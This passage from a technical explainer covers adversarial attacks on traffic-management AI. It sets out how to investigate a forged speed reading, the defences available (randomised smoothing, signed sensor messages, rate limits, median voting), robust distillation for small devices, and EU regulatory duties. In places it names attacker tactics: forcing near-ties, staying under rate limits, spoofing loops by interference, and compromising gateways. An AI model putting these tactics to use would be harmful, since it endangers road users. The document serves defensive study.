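This is a work in progress with invented examples, and the researchers have not tested it on a real vehicle. They assume the attacker knows every state and the chance of success in each. In their model, an attempt either produces the intended action or has no effect, but a real attempt might cause a different action.

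A wrong label from one camera may look harmless by itself, so an operator may dismiss it as an ordinary error. The investigator should also check what the next system did with that label. If only the component where the error appeared is fixed, the attacker may choose another route to the same target.

### A practical order of investigation

The checks below start with evidence that may soon disappear and with common causes that are easy to test. They use the earlier example of the forecast that fell from 55 to 20 mph.

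1. **Save the evidence.** Copy the readings, the forecast, the model version and the settings before anyone restarts a device or retrains the model. Use the last forecast known to be sound, or a historical average, in the meantime.
2. **Check the road.** Compare the readings with video, vehicle speeds or incident reports from a source that does not depend on the same sensors. If a lorry did block the lane at 5 p.m., the forecast may have been reasonable.
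3. **Repeat the calculation.** Run the saved input through the same model version, with the same rounding and other preparation. If the result is 55 mph, the error arose somewhere else, perhaps on the display or in a device that prepares data differently.
4. **Try the previous version.** If the old software gives 55 mph and the new version gives 20, the update is a suspect. This is not proof, because an adversarial input designed for the new model may simply fail to transfer to the old one. Testing both versions on ordinary readings from the same hour helps to separate these possibilities.
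5. **Find the readings responsible.** Replace one sensor's readings at a time with an estimate from its neighbours, then try groups of sensors, since an attacker may have altered several. Check whether the same sensors have a history of faults.
6. **Compare copies along the chain.** Look at the same reading as recorded by the sensor, the gateway and the centre. The first place where the copies differ shows where the value changed.
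7. **Look for access.** Check logins, changed settings and software installations at that place, and search for similar readings on other routes. Evidence of an intrusion may also create a legal duty to report it.

Drift needs a separate check over a longer period. The operator can plot the route's error by week and compare it with the error on other routes. A steady rise suggests drift, while a jump on the day of an update or roadworks suggests that the event caused it.

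These steps depend on records that the operator must start keeping before an incident. The most important are the original readings with synchronised timestamps, each device's status and error codes, every model and software version, and a log of who changed what. Contracts should give the investigator access to records that suppliers hold. The operator also needs to keep protected copies of the records, because an intruder who controls the gateway could alter its log to match the forged readings.

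For numerical sensors, storage should not be the main obstacle. In 2007 California's system handled about 2 GB a day from 22,000 loops. At that rate, 325 loops would produce about 30 MB a day. Video takes far more space and raises privacy concerns, so an operator might keep it briefly and save a longer extract only when a forecast changes sharply.

In the example, suppose both model versions forecast 20 mph from the saved input, the loop's own record implies 55 mph, and the gateway's output was 20 mph. The fault then lies in the gateway. If the gateway's software had just changed, running the loop's record through the old and new versions would test whether the change caused the fault. If it had not, the investigator would check the login records next. If the loop had kept no record, the investigator could not tell whether the loop sent a false signal or the signal was changed at the gateway,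 and would have to report the cause as unknown.

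## Defences an operator can deploy and duties the law imposes

The forged 20 mph reading in the last example did harm because the forecaster accepted it and navigation services acted on its forecast. An operator could have protected the model, the data sent to it, or the step from forecast to action. Each of these defences stops only some attacks.

### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool but proves nothing, so a better attack may still get through. Randomised smoothing comes with a proof. It adds noise to the input on purpose and takes a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get the largest possible guarantee from the votes alone. The method works with any classifier:

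1. Engineers train the classifier on noisy images so that it learns to cope with noise.
2. For each new image, a program makes many copies and adds fresh random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
3. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label wins. If the lead is too small to trust, the system gives no answer.
4. To issue a certificate, the program calculates a lower limit *p* on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get the winning label.

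The certified radius is then

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. No perturbation shorter than *R* can change the winning label. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the classifier labels 97,900 of 100,000 noisy copies "stop sign". With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 97.76%. That share corresponds to 2.01 standard deviations, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.01 = 0.50.

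The proof limits how much an attacker can change the vote. Altering the image shifts all the noisy copies, and in the worst case each shift of length σ reduces the winning label's margin by one standard deviation. A shift of 0.50 is twice σ, which could bring the share down to 50%, where "stop sign" might lose.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs:

| Noise σ | Certified radius | Correct, no attack | Correct and certified |
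|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

These radii are small. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour photograph by one brightness step gives a perturbation of length √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.5, three times the radius in the first row. A sticker that changes 1,000 values by 100 steps has a length of about 12. The certificate therefore does not rule out physical attacks. It also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a certified label can still be wrong.

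An attacker can also aim for a near-tie, which makes the system return no answer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A camera that keeps returning no answer may be little better than one that returns a wrong answer.

A certificate requires 100,000 runs of the classifier, which took 110 seconds per photograph. At that speed, one machine could certify about 785 photographs a day. Voting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. It gave the right label for 65% of images and no answer for 12%. Using 10,000 copies reduced the share without an answer to 1%. Newer chips are faster than those of 2019, but the number of runs stays the same.

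*Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still ranks smoothing as the leading certified method for changes measured by length, and describes a variant, denoised smoothing, that is easier to use because it avoids training a classifier from scratch. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that researchers have extended smoothing to other kinds of change, while others have published negative results about it.

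### Protecting the data channel

A roadside sensor can protect its readings much as connected vehicles sign their messages. To each reading it attaches a short code, calculated from that reading, a message counter and a secret key that the centre also holds. The counter stops an attacker from replaying a genuine old message reporting 20 mph, because the message's number would be out of date.

Like a signature, the code protects a reading only after the sensor has produced it. An attacker can still use electromagnetic interference to make the loop sense a vehicle that isn't there, or take the key from an unlocked cabinet.

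Limiting what one sender can report reduces the damage from a hijacked device. At the simulated Cologne junction, the delay grew with the number of fake vehicles the controller accepted. Saleh and colleagues proposed limiting how fast a reported queue can grow, which might also help. If at most one vehicle can join every two seconds, a queue can grow by no more than five vehicles between decisions ten seconds apart.

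A patient attacker can stay under such limits, and one with many false identities can spread the fake vehicles among those identities. A strict limit also discards real data. If 15 cars queued in one lane after a football match, a controller with a cap of ten vehicles per lane would miss five of them.

Comparing independent sensors catches some of what these limits miss. If a loop falsely reports 20 mph while a camera reports 54 and passing phones report 56, the average is 43 mph, but the median is 54, which is one of the genuine readings. The median tolerates one false value among three sources and two among five.

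The sources have to be independent in practice. Three loops behind one gateway count as a single source, because one break-in can change the readings from all three. Sensor failures also weaken the check, because if one of three sources is missing and the other two disagree, the operator cannot tell which is right. An attacker who controls most of the sources defeats the comparison.

### Limiting what a wrong output can do

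Some traffic-light rules work regardless of sensor readings. Suppose a junction has four approaches that take turns, and none may hold the green for more than 40 seconds. The longest wait for a green is then 3 × 40 = 120 seconds, plus the changeovers. False readings cannot lengthen this wait, because the rule uses only a clock. An attacker can still make every green last the full 40 seconds all day, which wastes time but cannot block an approach.

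Switching to fixed timing is a more drastic fallback, and it can make waits longer. In the Cologne simulation, the fixed plan caused longer waits than any attack within realistic limits, so an attacker might set off an alarm just to trigger the switch. It would be better to switch only when an independent measurement shows that waits exceed those under the fixed plan, or when all sensor data is lost. Tailoring the fixed plan to the time of day would also reduce the delays it causes.

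People can review only a small share of automatic decisions. A controller that decides every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day at one junction. Staff could instead review only rare decisions with large effects, such as diverting traffic off a freeway, before they take effect. Reviewing ten of these a day at two minutes each would take 20 minutes. A false jam could still mislead a reviewer who sees only the forged readings, so the reviewer needs a camera or another separate source.

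### Robust models on small devices

Many roadside devices run on batteries or very small processors. Even the form of smoothing that needs less computation runs the classifier 100 times per image, using roughly 100 times the energy of a single run. Adversarial training adds no computation once the model is in use, but it may help small models less than large ones.

In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer the robustness of a large model to a small one. Their classifier identifies which of 11 methods a radio signal uses to carry data, which helps with monitoring the airwaves. The attacker adds a faint signal to make the classifier give a wrong answer.

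The researchers first gave a large transformer adversarial training. A transformer is a network that learns which parts of its input to relate to each other, and its attention maps record the strength of those relations. The small network *S* then learned from attacked signals by minimising

$$\text{CE}\big(S(x_{\text{adv}}),\,y\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\big\|A_T^{k}-A_S^{1}\big\|_2 + \sum_{k=2}^{4}\big\|A_T^{k}-A_S^{2}\big\|_2$$

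The first term is the usual classification loss. The other terms push the attention maps *A* of the small network's two layers towards those of the large network *T*, which has four layers. Engineers call this kind of transfer "distillation".

In the strongest attacks tested on the main data set, the added signal had one-tenth the power of the background noise and one-hundredth that of the genuine signal. The table gives accuracy under white-box attack. Figures marked "about" come from differences the researchers report.

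| Model | Parameters | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, adversarial training | 801,675 | – | 63.1% |
| Small, adversarial training | 230,699 | about 58% | 50.8% |
| Small, distilled | 230,699 | 71.7% | about 63% |

Under PGD attack, the distilled network matched the large one while using 29% as many parameters. At four bytes per parameter, it needs about 0.9 MB of memory instead of 3.2 MB. When the attacker had to design the PGD attack on a smaller surrogate network, the distilled network classified 80% of inputs correctly.

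The network still misread more than a third of the signals under PGD, and an attacker who transmits more power could cause more errors. Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 test signals from this data set, all at one signal-to-noise ratio. They ran the networks on a desktop graphics card, so the results don't show how fast the small network would run on a low-power device or how long a battery would last.

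Such devices are also hard to update, even though a model installed today may face attacks invented years later. Over a radio link that carries 1 kB per second, a 0.9 MB model takes about 15 minutes to arrive, and the device has to stay awake throughout. An operator could instead run the model on the gateway, where updates are easier, but the device's data would then have to cross a link that an attacker may control.

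### Whether the EU AI Act covers road traffic

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its main technical duties on providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. They may also use backup and fail-safe plans to make systems robust against faults and errors.

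A city that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer" with duties of its own. It must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Those logs could help with the kind of investigation described in the previous section.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components used in managing road traffic. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret that list. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's summary, *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

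The European Commission gives AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as an example of a system that directly affects road safety. It says a system that analyses traffic flow but triggers no changes does not. A learned signal controller would therefore probably be high-risk, while a forecaster that only supplies a dashboard probably would not. If the forecaster feeds the controller and their joint output materially influences a decision, the Commission would assess the two as one system. Adding a human approver does not by itself take a system off the high-risk list.

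The legal position has been less certain since July, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems meant only to improve efficiency do not have a safety function, so the supplier of a signal controller might argue that its product only shortens queues. The Commission's examples weaken that argument because they list blocked ambulances and a higher risk of accidents among the results of a failure. But the examples predate the new definition, and the final guidelines may differ.

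Other systems discussed earlier probably fall outside Article 15. The Commission's reasoning suggests that an intrusion detector is not high-risk if it monitors an energy network solely for cybersecurity and is separate from the equipment that controls the grid. Sign recognition in cars comes mainly under vehicle law, which is due to adopt corresponding requirements later.

The July regulation also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. For uses such as road traffic, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by EU product-safety law, they start on 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

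A provider that lawfully supplied at least one unit of a model before the cut-off date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until the provider significantly changes the design. The 2024 Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The exemption could give a supplier a reason to delay a redesign that would make an old controller more robust.

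### Incident reporting, standards and guidance

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law of 2024, applies to manufacturers of connected products. From 11 September 2026, it requires them to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. If an intruder used a software flaw in a gateway to forge speed readings, the gateway's manufacturer would have to report it. It is less clear whether a sticker that fools a camera's classifier counts as exploiting a vulnerability. The city has no reporting duty under this Act unless it is also the manufacturer.

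A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard that covers adversarial attacks. It sets out 13 principles for securing a system from design to disposal, including threat assessment, testing, security updates and monitoring. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

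Two other documents are also voluntary. The NIST taxonomy of 2025 gives engineers common terms for attacks and describes the limits of known defences. In December 2025, US and Australian agencies and their partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in systems that control physical equipment and recommends human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms.

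| Document | Whom it binds | Date | Required accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems in the EU | Applies to road traffic from 2 December 2027 | An "appropriate" level, with no number |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers of connected products sold in the EU | Applies from 11 September 2026 | None |
| ETSI standard | Nobody by itself | Adopted 8 December 2025 | No score among its 13 principles |
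| NIST taxonomy | Nobody | Published in 2025 | None |
| Guidance on operational technology | Nobody | Published in December 2025 | None |

Tekeste and colleagues note in their survey that rules and standards can require robustness checks but do not directly ensure that a system is technically robust. A city that wants a measurable level of robustness has to write one into its contract. For a route forecast, the contract could set the largest acceptable error on any five-sensor corridor. It would also need to specify the attack, including the number of steps and whether the attacker knows the defence. In one of Zhang's tests, a defended forecaster's error more than quadrupled when the attacker was given more steps, so a supplier free to choose the test could report a flattering result.
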